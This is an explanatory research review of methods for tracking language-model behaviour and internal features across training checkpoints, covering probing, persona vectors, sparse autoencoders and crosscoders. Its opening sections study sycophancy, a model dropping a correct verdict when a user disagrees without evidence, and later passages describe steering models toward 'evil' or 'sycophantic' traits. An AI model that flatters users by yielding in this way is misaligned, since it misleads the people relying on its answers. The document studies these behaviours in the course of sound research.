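In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) looked for changes of this kind in sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up an answer because the user disagrees, even though the user has given no new evidence. They ran 240 short moral accounts through 741 checkpoints. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each the training path that leads to one released model, and 504 of them were from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

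In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The prompt asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai don't let the model answer at first. They insert a verdict themselves and run every item once with each verdict, so that all checkpoints start from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The main measure of yielding is:

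S_op = ½ · Σ [flip(r, opposing) − flip(r, neutral)], summed over the two inserted verdicts r

Here flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from the inserted one. The neutral remark is an essential control because, at the end of the first training stage of OLMo 3 7B, flip was 0.46 even when the user hadn't disagreed.

In that model, S_op rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. According to the published averages, the probability of a flip rose from about 0.70 to 0.91 after an opposing opinion and fell from 0.46 to about 0.32 after a neutral remark. About 0.14 of the 0.35 increase in S_op therefore came from the model keeping its answer more often after a neutral remark.

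Huang and Cai also recorded how strongly the opposing opinion affected each item, and tested whether one checkpoint's item effects could predict another's. Some items flip easily without any pressure, which would make two checkpoints look alike, so they first made a prediction from the unpressured answers alone. They then added the item effects and measured the improvement:

I = 1 − (squared error with the item effects) / (squared error without them)

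If the item effects reduce the error from 100 to 90, I is 0.10. During pretraining of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models, the median I for neighbouring checkpoints ranged from 0.01 to 0.13. The K2-Horizon models had higher medians, 0.60 and 0.43. After pretraining, when developers train a model to follow instructions and match people's preferences, I was between 0.65 and 0.99 for neighbouring OLMo and Tülu 3 checkpoints.

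Neighbouring checkpoints can still have something in common despite these low figures, because the quantity I excludes whatever the unpressured answers can predict. In released models, those answers typically explain about 71 per cent of the variation in how a stated opinion affects the moral items. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from incidental features of the prompt, such as the order of the two possible answers. Huang and Cai checked for this most thoroughly in the released models.

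The results are still a reason to avoid the common shortcut of picking the 20 items on which the finished model yields most and tracing only those back through training. If earlier checkpoints yield just as much but on other items, this selection will tend to make the behaviour look weaker early in training and date its onset too late. The K2-Horizon 3.7B model yielded from its first available checkpoint, but its item effects during pretraining predicted little about the released model's. Researchers can test for this with a file that has one row per item and one column per checkpoint, which they can't reconstruct from averages.

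### Reading the model in the same way

The same text can produce different activations if the program that reads the model has changed. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can also determine which examples a study includes. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) kept only sentences in which the studied word was a single token, which left 358 examples for an OLMo model but 284 for a Llama model. The tokeniser normally stays fixed within one run, but researchers who compare model families should use only the examples that meet the criterion in every model.

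Many models are trained with a special token at the start of each text, and only some software adds it automatically. This token shifts every other token by one position. In the prefix-matching test for induction heads, a program that ignored the shift would score one wrong position and miss the last one. A perfect induction head would then score 0.67 instead of 1 on a sequence of three tokens repeated once, and 0.98 on a sequence of 50. The start token can also change the attention pattern, because many heads attend to the first position when no other position is relevant.

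Prompt format can matter more. Huang and Cai presented the same exchanges with plain speaker labels and with each model's own chat template. Item effects under the two formats correlated at 0.72 to 0.96 in 11 of 17 released models, but at only 0.18 to 0.54 in the other six. The sudden rise in OLMo 3 7B appeared with plain labels. With the chat template, the early checkpoints failed a comprehension test, so there was no reliable starting level to compare. The test has 102 stories with known answers, and a checkpoint passes if it separates wrong from acceptable actions with a score of at least 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5.

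Researchers must also choose which token's activations to read and use the same position at every checkpoint. If they use the last token of the prompt, they need to check how the software pads short texts to a common length, because padding on the right can put a filler token in the last position. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports that, when the generated text was identical across runs, probing classifiers were 94.6 per cent accurate at the last prompt token and 87.7 per cent at the twentieth generated token. Researchers who switched from the first of these positions to the second between checkpoints could mistake the drop for a loss of information during training.

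### Numerical precision and batch size

Khatri's main subject is rounding. Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can depend on the batch size, here the number of texts processed together during measurement. Rounding also depends on the number format. Of the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 keeps fewer digits than float16, and both keep far fewer than the 32-bit float32.

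Khatri trained 768 probing classifiers on activations from three finished models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers identified either the sentiment of sentences from film reviews or spam in text messages. Each learned from activations recorded at a batch size of 4 in one number format, and Khatri then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in all the usable formats. For a smaller group of classifiers, he also compared individual verdicts between pairs of runs:

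| Token read | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the last prompt token, the largest change in accuracy in any of 1,392 tests was 0.47 points. In float32, a different batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. Most of the changes at later tokens occurred because rounding sometimes altered which token the model ranked first, and the model then continued with different text. When two bfloat16 runs differed only in batch size, their text had diverged by the twentieth token in 25 per cent of cases. Much of this did not show up in accuracy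 because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

Researchers can mostly avoid the problem by running the same text through every checkpoint instead of having each one generate its own. They would need to do this even if the arithmetic were exact, because different checkpoints write different text, and comparing activations on that text mixes the effects of changes in the model with those of changes in its input.

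Khatri's reassuring result for prompts may not apply to every measurement. He tested finished models on two fairly easy tasks, and expects classifiers to be more sensitive when the classes are harder to separate. In bfloat16, a change of batch size altered the activations by about 1 per cent. That hardly affects a clear decision between two classes, but checkpoints only a few steps apart may differ by no more than that. Measures based on each text's nearest neighbours are also more sensitive to rounding, which replaced about 5 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours in the same comparison.

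Rounding can also make the measurement fail altogether. The largest number float16 can store is 65,504, and activations in Gemma 3 4B exceed it. As a result, 80 per cent of the stored data for that model was invalid, and Khatri excluded all of it. A researcher should check every checkpoint for invalid values, since activations can grow during training and a format that works for an early checkpoint may fail for a later one.

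### What changes during training besides what the model has learned

Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it later, and they may also change the data or the batch size. Any one of these changes can affect a measurement.

A simplified model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose that the loss is ½aw², a bowl with its lowest point at zero. Each step uses a random batch of B examples, so the gradient contains a random error ξ with variance σ²/B:

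w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (a · w(t) + ξ)

The weight moves towards zero but never settles there, because each new error pushes it away again. After many steps, its variance levels off at about

ησ² / (2aB)

when ηa is small. If the learning rate η falls to a tenth, the weight's typical distance from the lowest point shrinks by a factor of about three. A tenfold increase in batch size has the same effect. Real networks are far more complicated, but the lesson carries over: a structure that noise had blurred can become clearer when the learning rate falls, even if the model has learned nothing new.

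The warm-up makes it harder to date an onset early in training. In the Pythia models it lasts 1,430 steps. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, used Pythia checkpoints to study whether recent changes in the weights predict the next ones. They took their first measurement at step 7,000 so that even the earliest checkpoint it uses, from step 2,000, falls after the warm-up. Researchers who study induction heads can't avoid the warm-up this way, because the expected onset in Pythia, at roughly step 390, falls within it.

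Changes in the data are harder to interpret because they often coincide with other changes. The jump in yielding in OLMo 3 7B suggests that instruction data cause sycophancy, but Apertus doesn't easily fit this explanation. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, yet its S_op stayed low through the end of pretraining, when it was 0.10, and rose to 0.27 only after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers. Huang and Cai say that data, training objectives, duration and model size change together across the models they studied, so they can tell when a change happened but not what caused it.

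### When the learning rate and the data change together

Ashoff and Rodu's study of OLMo 2 1B is an example of this problem. They used example sentences from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. At each checkpoint, they took the activation vector of one word in each sentence and described how these vectors join into clusters as the distance allowed between neighbours increases. They then compared the resulting curves with those of other checkpoints and of a baseline in which all words are equally far apart.

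Ashoff and Rodu sampled 15 checkpoints from the long first stage of training and 15 from the second. In the first stage, the structure moved away from that of the untrained model, but unevenly. In the second stage, the developers reduced the learning rate linearly to zero in three separate runs. Ashoff and Rodu found that the structures were dissimilar while the learning rate was high and converged as it approached zero. They conclude that the structure converges as the models stabilise.

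Some of that settling is inevitable. If each update is proportional to the learning rate, the first tenth of a straight-line decay contains 19 per cent of the stage's total movement and the last tenth only 1 per cent, so almost any measurement would level off by the end of such a run. Agreement between the three runs would be more informative, because levelling off alone wouldn't produce it.

The second stage also uses a different mixture of data. Halfway through it, the learning rate has fallen by half and the model has processed half of the new data. Because the two change together at every step, any change in semantic structure that tracks the learning rate also tracks the amount of new data. Three runs can't separate their effects, because each run repeats both changes.

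To separate them, researchers would have to start several runs from the last checkpoint of the first stage:

| | Learning rate held constant | Learning rate falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | continues the first stage | tests the learning rate alone |
| **New data** | tests the data alone | the actual second stage |

If the structure settled with the old data and a falling learning rate, the new data would not be necessary for it to settle. But it might settle fully only when both changed, so all four runs are useful.

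The final OLMo 2 1B model is an average of the weights from the ends of the three second-stage runs. Averaging tends to cancel random differences between runs, much as a lower learning rate reduces noise, but no training step produced these weights. A graph should therefore show the released model as a separate point, not as the last checkpoint on a line.

### Defective and duplicate checkpoint files

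Even when everything else is held constant, a checkpoint file can contain the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues concluded that the file for step 116,000 of Pythia 1B holds weights from another training run, and has done so since it was first uploaded. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, but those at step 116,000 are different. That file is also the only checkpoint of this model that was exported by a different release process. Anyone who plots every released checkpoint of Pythia 1B may see a sudden change at step 116,000 that disappears at the next checkpoint.

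Wang and colleagues used the five updates before each starting checkpoint to predict how the weights would move next, so the bad file was part of the history for every starting point from step 116,000 to 121,000. It was also the endpoint of some predictions, such as those made five checkpoints ahead from step 111,000. For that prediction length, it spoiled 7 of the 123 starting points. They excluded only the affected results, but left Pythia 1B out of their comparisons across model sizes.

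Researchers can search for such files by comparing each checkpoint with its two neighbours. If d(s, t) is the distance between the weights at checkpoints s and t, they can compute

R(t) = [d(t − 1, t) + d(t, t + 1)] / d(t − 1, t + 1)

R is 1 if the weights move in a straight line, and about 1.4 if two equal steps are at right angles. If the neighbours are 10 units apart and the middle checkpoint is 500 units from each of them (invented numbers), R is 100. It is safer to look for a value far above those at other steps in the same run than to use a fixed threshold, because weights sometimes reverse direction in normal training. Wang and colleagues found that after an early period, most of the weights in Pythia 70M were more likely to reverse direction than to continue.

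Huang and Cai found that some public checkpoints with different names had identical weights, and they counted each set of weights only once. If a graph plots such duplicates as separate training steps, it shows a flat stretch that looks like a pause in learning.

Training logs can also be inconsistent or incomplete. According to Wang and colleagues, the public loss record for Pythia 410M joins two runs at step 35,000, and the losses differ by up to 0.019 where the runs overlap. The record for Pythia 1B begins at step 2,001, so researchers can't use it to check the loss when induction heads are expected to form.

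### Checks that catch each fault

The most useful check is to measure the same checkpoint at the start and end of the study. Its weights have not changed, so any difference larger than rounding error must come from the inputs, the software or the settings. Researchers should also measure the checkpoints in random order. If a setting changes partway through the study, the error will then be scattered along the training curve instead of appearing as a jump at one step.

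These checks can't detect a wrong file or a change in the training schedule, which need tests of their own:

| Fault | How it may appear | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixture of items | A jump in the average | Compare hashes of the probe set, and plot each kind of item separately |
| Items that appeared in training | A rise on those items only | Search the training data, and repeat with newly written items |
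| Narrow choice of text | A consistent but wrong description of a neuron | Repeat with text from several sources |
| Unreadable answers | A rise or fall as the model learns the format | Report the share of readable answers at each checkpoint |
| A checkpoint that doesn't understand the task | A low or erratic early score | Test it on questions with known answers |
| Changed tokens or positions | A jump at every item after a software update | Print the tokens and mark the one whose activations the program reads |
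| Rounding error | Small changes on individual items | Repeat with another batch size and count the items that change |
| Number format with too small a range | Invalid or missing values | Count invalid values at every checkpoint and layer |
| Change in learning rate, data or batch size | A bend or jump at a planned step | Mark every planned change on the graph, and train separate runs that change one setting each |
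| Duplicate file | A flat stretch | Compare hashes of the weights |
| Wrong file | A spike at one checkpoint | Compare R(t) with its values elsewhere in the run |

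## How can one feature be followed while the model's internal coordinates move?

Language models often represent a property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, as a direction in activation space. When the property is present, the activation vector has a larger component in that direction. Researchers call a property represented this way a feature. Training can rotate the direction without changing what the model does, so a researcher who keeps measuring along the old direction may conclude that the feature has vanished when it has only moved. Keeping the inputs and software fixed doesn't prevent this mistake, because the direction changes within the model itself.

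The later layers can compensate for such a turn. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. If training rotates the activations by R and also changes W to WRᵀ, the result is the same as before:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

The loss depends only on what the model finally predicts, so nothing in it holds the internal directions in place.

### Frozen and refitted readers

In a model whose activations have only two entries, an early checkpoint might represent a feature of strength x as h = (x, 0). A reader is a vector r whose dot product with h estimates x, and here r = (1, 0) recovers x exactly. By a later checkpoint, the feature's direction has turned by 60 degrees, and the same input gives h = (0.5x, 0.87x).

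| Reader | Signal at the early checkpoint | Signal at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at (1, 0) | x | 0.5x |
| Refitted, now (0.5, 0.87) | x | x |

The frozen reader receives only half of the signal that the refitted reader receives in full. How much this lowers its accuracy depends on the noise. Suppose that x is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and that each entry of h also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The refitted reader then classifies 84 per cent of nouns correctly and the frozen one 69 per cent. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the frozen reader still classifies 99.4 per cent correctly, despite the large turn. After a turn of 90 degrees, it would do no better than chance. Another feature might also have moved into the old direction, in which case the frozen reader would respond to that feature instead.

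A probe trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another tests whether the information is still encoded in the same place, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint tests whether a classifier can find the information anywhere in the layer. Neither test shows whether the model uses the information, because that depends on the weights in later layers, which also change during training.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares all three ways of reading. It studies the readout, the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, with one row for each token. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are" when it uses its own readout. With the readout from the end of training, the same activation gives "are" the higher logit. In Pythia 6.9B, a refitted classifier distinguished singular from plural subjects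 almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. Substituting the readout of any other intermediate checkpoint didn't improve that choice. Dating this feature by the model's answers would therefore place it later than dating it with a classifier.

Applying a later checkpoint's readout to earlier activations can also mislead. On step-1,000 activations from Pythia 1B, replacing the step-1,000 readout with the final one raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent. The gain depended on how the two readouts were oriented relative to each other, so it doesn't by itself show that the early readout was lagging behind. Better evidence comes from small models in which they varied only the readout's learning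 rate. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap between a classifier and the model's own predictions, although they ran each setting only once.

### Persona vectors through pretraining

The study of persona vectors by Moskvoretskii and colleagues uses both approaches on a full-sized model. They took 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A model in pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character instead. One prompt introduces Alex, who intends to cause harm, and asks what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A second prompt describes a harmless Alex. Another language model scores the continuations, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that show the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

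v = mean(h while writing as the evil Alex) − mean(h while writing as the harmless Alex)

To test a vector, they add it to the activations while the model answers neutral questions:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of the activations in the model under test, and c is a constant. Without μ, the same push would be stronger at a checkpoint with short activations than at one with long activations.

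The refitted version of the experiment used each checkpoint's own vector. The evil vector had nearly its full effect at the earliest checkpoints where extraction worked, while the humorous vector had very little effect even at the end of pretraining. How often a checkpoint could write in character on request was a poor predictor of its vector's strength.

In the frozen version, the researchers applied vectors from early checkpoints to the fully pretrained model and to the chat models built from it. Steering changes the activations instead of reading them, but the same distinction applies. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of about 73 degrees, but they still steered the later models. That cosine is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

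Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through training, but their results support only the weaker claim that the early direction still produces the trait. This effect may come entirely from the part it shares with the final vector, or the remaining part may also produce the trait in another way. Researchers could test this by removing the shared part and steering with the rest.

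Some of the vector's turn between checkpoints may come from changes in the text used to compute it rather than in the model's internals, because each checkpoint wrote its own text. Over training, the evil character became more sadistic, and the sycophantic one avoided difficult subjects less often. Using the same texts for every checkpoint would prevent this.

The prompt format seems to matter less. Evil vectors extracted from character descriptions, dialogue and stories each increased the trait in the other formats too. But vectors from early checkpoints did not always keep working later in training. In Apertus, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

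### What a refitted classifier can learn by itself

Refitting solves the problem of rotation but creates another. A probing classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the model has worked out. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For a task such as naming each word's part of speech, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a 3 and "ran" always a 1. These labels mean nothing, so a classifier can get them right only by memorising words. They then compute

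selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two classifiers name the part of speech correctly 97 per cent of the time, but the first scores 70 per cent on the control task and the second scores 93. Their selectivities are 27 and 4 points. The second classifier may have just memorised which words are nouns.

Researchers need to compute selectivity at every checkpoint, because the control score can change too. If real accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent while control accuracy rises from 60 to 75, selectivity falls from 20 to 15 points. Real accuracy may then have risen only because the activations identify individual words more clearly. Even a network with random weights gives different words different activations, so a classifier can do well before the network is trained. He and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on activations from step 0,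 on the prompt's tokens alone, and on random numbers.

Word identity can even determine the order in which features seem to appear. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained classifiers for four properties at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Each had to tell apart two nearly identical sentences, and the onset was the first checkpoint at which average accuracy across the layers reached 70 per cent. He also measured how well a simple classifier could do from the words alone, without the model:

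| Property | Example of the difference | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content of one word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral content that depends on context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammaticality | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 |

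The onset comes earlier when the sentences are easier to separate by their words, so these dates don't show that the model learns about morality before grammar.

To check that the third classifier relied on more than individual words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words with the other three. In the finished model it was 84.8 per cent accurate on the fourth kind, compared with 59.8 per cent for a classifier given only the words. Over training, its accuracy on the fourth kind rose from about 55 per cent at step 0 to 78 per cent at step 5,000, and levelled off at around 82 per cent by step 9,000. A classifier using only word identity couldn't have produced that rise.

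### Looking for change after accuracy levels off

The first of these classifiers was 94 per cent accurate by step 4,000 and 95 per cent accurate at step 36,000. Once a classifier is close to its ceiling, its accuracy can't show whether the representation is still changing. Reblitz-Richardson proposes to measure how much noise the classifier can withstand. He trains it on clean activations, adds random noise to the test activations, and records the critical noise:

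σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 60 per cent, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each entry of ε is an independent random number with standard deviation σ, and the experiment tries seven levels from 0.1 to 100. A low σ* means that the representation is fragile. Critical noise is high if the two classes lie far apart, or if many directions carry the same information. These are the averages over all 16 layers:

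| Step | Accuracy | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 9.12 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.31 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.44 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.56 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.69 |

The representation seems to become about four times more fragile after step 4,000 while accuracy stays flat, but nearly all of this apparent change comes from the scale of the activations, which also affects σ*. If every activation shrinks to a third of its size and nothing else changes, the classes move three times closer together and a third as much noise is enough to confuse them. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement with each layer's activations rescaled to the same typical size, σ* was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

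He describes scale as a problem only for comparisons between layers and recommends the raw measure within a layer, including across checkpoints. But his own correction suggests that scale can also be a problem within a layer, because rescaling also removed the decline over time. Either the activations of individual layers changed size during training, or retraining the classifier on rescaled activations made a difference. In either case, a checkpoint study should report the rescaled measure.

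Fragility may still detect differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables, one on Darwin's prose and one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The classifiers' final accuracies were within one point of each other. After correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its difference from the fables copy barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.91).

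### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of matching

A probing classifier can follow only a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input, here an activation vector h. It first computes a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

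ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The learned directions dᵢ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h has dimensions. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers read the texts on which fᵢ is largest to find out what feature i represents.

If a researcher trained a separate autoencoder for every checkpoint, feature 512 in one dictionary would be unrelated to feature 512 in the next. There are three main ways to connect features across checkpoints.

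The simplest method is to train one dictionary of thousands of feature directions, typically on the finished model, and apply it unchanged to every checkpoint. This misses features whose directions have changed. It also misses features that the model used early and then lost, which are the subject of Saphra's argument about vestigial structure. The reconstruction error rises when the dictionary no longer fits, so measuring it at each checkpoint gives some warning.

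*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) introduces SAE-Track, which trains a series of autoencoders, starting each from the weights of the previous one. Feature 512 therefore starts with its previous direction and only has to adjust to the new checkpoint. This works best if neighbouring checkpoints are similar. After a large change, an entry could come to represent a different feature while keeping its old number, so researchers should check that its direction and the texts that activate it most strongly change gradually. The study compared directions this way in three Pythia models, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

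The third method is the crosscoder, which reads several checkpoints together. The researcher runs the same token through every checkpoint and collects the activations a_t, one for each checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from all of them and rebuilds each activation with that checkpoint's own directions:

f = ReLU(Σ_t W_enc,t a_t + b_enc)

â_t = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,t + b_t

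The loss adds up the errors and the penalties over all checkpoints:

L = Σ_t ‖a_t − â_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ,t‖

Here ‖dᵢ,t‖ is the length, or norm, of feature i's direction at checkpoint t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-dimensional example, the crosscoder can use the direction (1, 0) for the early checkpoint and (0.5, 0.87) for the later one. Both have length 1, so the crosscoder records that the feature changed direction without losing strength.

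The norm also indicates when a feature exists. At a checkpoint where the feature helps to rebuild the activations, a direction with a large norm lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Training pushes the norm towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't exist, because any length there adds to both the error and the penalty. A feature with norms of 0.01, 0.02, 0.60 and 1.00 at four successive checkpoints would appear to form between the second and the third.

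### What crosscoders have found

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and a modified penalty instead of the simple sum above. Most features fell into two groups. "Initialization features" were present at step 0, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. "Emergent features" began to form mainly around step 1,000.

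Once formed, most emergent features stayed above 30 per cent of their peak norm in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This is a stronger result than it sounds, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so even a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present in only 66 per cent of them.

Ge and colleagues also report that feature directions before and after about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. This may reflect new features forming rather than existing ones turning, because the comparison covers emergent features, whose norms are close to zero before they form, and the direction of a near-zero vector means little. If existing features did turn that far, a frozen reader would pick up almost none of their signal after that step.

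Simpler features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated 100 emergent features for complexity, and those that peaked later were somewhat more complex, but the correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The late timing of the induction features seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' estimate that the first induction heads in Pythia appear around step 390. Both may be right, since a head could learn to copy arbitrary tokens long before the middle layer develops separate features for particular kinds of repetition.

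Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and focused on grammar. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the pattern of activations changed markedly, and trained crosscoders on two or three at a time. For Pythia 1B, the main set was the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They also studied OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B.

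A feature can exist without affecting the task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated the indirect effect (IE) of each feature, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if the feature were set to zero. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(c₁)| + |IE(c₂)| + |IE(c₃)|)

In Pythia 1B, a feature for the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Early on, the important features tended to respond to particular words or word pieces. Later ones more often responded to grammatical groups and kept changing after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, features shared between languages later replaced several that were specific to one language at 6 billion tokens. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and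 Portuguese had many important features in common, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

These shares don't measure how large an effect is. A feature with a negligible effect at one checkpoint and none at the others scores 1 at that checkpoint, so Bayazit and colleagues looked only at features with large effects. The formula also ignores the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another looks like one with a stable role. The effects are estimated from gradients, and the researchers caution that these estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

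### False births and deaths

The penalty in the crosscoder loss can make a weak feature look absent. Suppose that a feature has true strength s at a checkpoint and that f = 1. The crosscoder chooses the norm n that minimises

(s − n)² + λn

The answer is n = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the feature's growth over three checkpoints would look like this:

| True strength | Norm in the crosscoder |
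|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink a feature to zero at the first checkpoint, so the feature seems to appear only at the second even though it already existed. Penalties that level off for strong features reduce this shrinkage, but they can still remove weak features.

Rotation can cause a different error. When a feature turns, the crosscoder can represent it as one feature with a different direction at each checkpoint, or as two features, one with norm 1 at the early checkpoint and 0 at the later one, and the other with the reverse. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have a total penalty of 2λ, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder shows one feature turning or one disappearing and another appearing. Only the limited size of the dictionary favours the first description.

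Minder and colleagues identified both errors in 2025 when they compared a pretrained model with its chat version. Many features that the standard crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone also existed in the pretrained one. In a checkpoint study, researchers can look for pairs in which one feature fades as another grows, and check whether the same texts activate both. They can also train a probing classifier for the feature at the checkpoints where its norm is near zero. If the classifier succeeds and passes the controls, those checkpoints contain information about the feature that the norm doesn't reflect. Ge and colleagues used linear classifiers for a similar check.

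Results also depend on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose, cited by He and colleagues, showed that autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features. This matters less for broad patterns than for individual features. When He and colleagues trained crosscoders on the rows of the readout matrix, the period of greatest change fell between about steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of 21 dictionaries for Pythia, and in the neighbouring period in the other one. But the proportions of features that faded early, lasted or emerged late varied with the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty. Researchers therefore need to check a claim about one numbered feature in another dictionary, where they have to find the feature's counterpart by its direction and top texts.

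### Plausible features in an untrained network

A feature can have a convincing description even if the model hasn't learned it. In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found features that scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. This is probably because even a random network gives each token a characteristic activation. The autoencoder can then find a direction for a token such as "vocal", and the texts that activate the feature most will all contain that word. Ge and colleagues found such single-token features before training, at step 0.

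Bayazit and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autoencoders did poorly on random models. That study used models of board games, whose features researchers can check against the actual position on the board. The two results are compatible, since the texts that activate a feature can look coherent to a judge even if the feature represents nothing the model needs for its task.

Researchers can correct for this by running the step-0 checkpoint through the whole procedure, including the automated descriptions. If 60 per cent of features get a good description at step 0 and 65 per cent at step 10,000, only the 5-point difference can be credited to training. Including step 0 can also show that a feature existed before training began. In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), about a third of the features labelled "scaffold carriers" at step 1,000 in two Pythia models were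 already weakly active at step 0, so training had strengthened them rather than created them.

However, including the untrained checkpoint in a crosscoder can produce many short-lived features. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24 per cent of the readout features faded early in training. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the figure was 0.02 per cent. Researchers who report many short-lived features should therefore refit without the earliest checkpoints to see how many remain.

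### When a role passes to another component

Even a perfectly tracked feature may not account for a behaviour throughout training. Ge and colleagues measured how much each feature in Pythia 160M contributed to choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns became useful first. Three other features then became the largest contributor, one after another. The first marked compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk", and the other two marked the ends of such phrases, one more accurately than the other. Those two have almost the same description, so the crosscoder could have split a single feature in two, which would explain part of the change. The shift from the first feature is harder to explain this way because its description is broader.

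Attention heads can also exchange roles. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges et al. traced the groups of components that carry out simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. They found that different heads could do the same job at different times while the overall procedure stayed the same. He et al. caution that some of the head scores in that study depend on the readout, so a score can change when the readout changes, even if the head does not.

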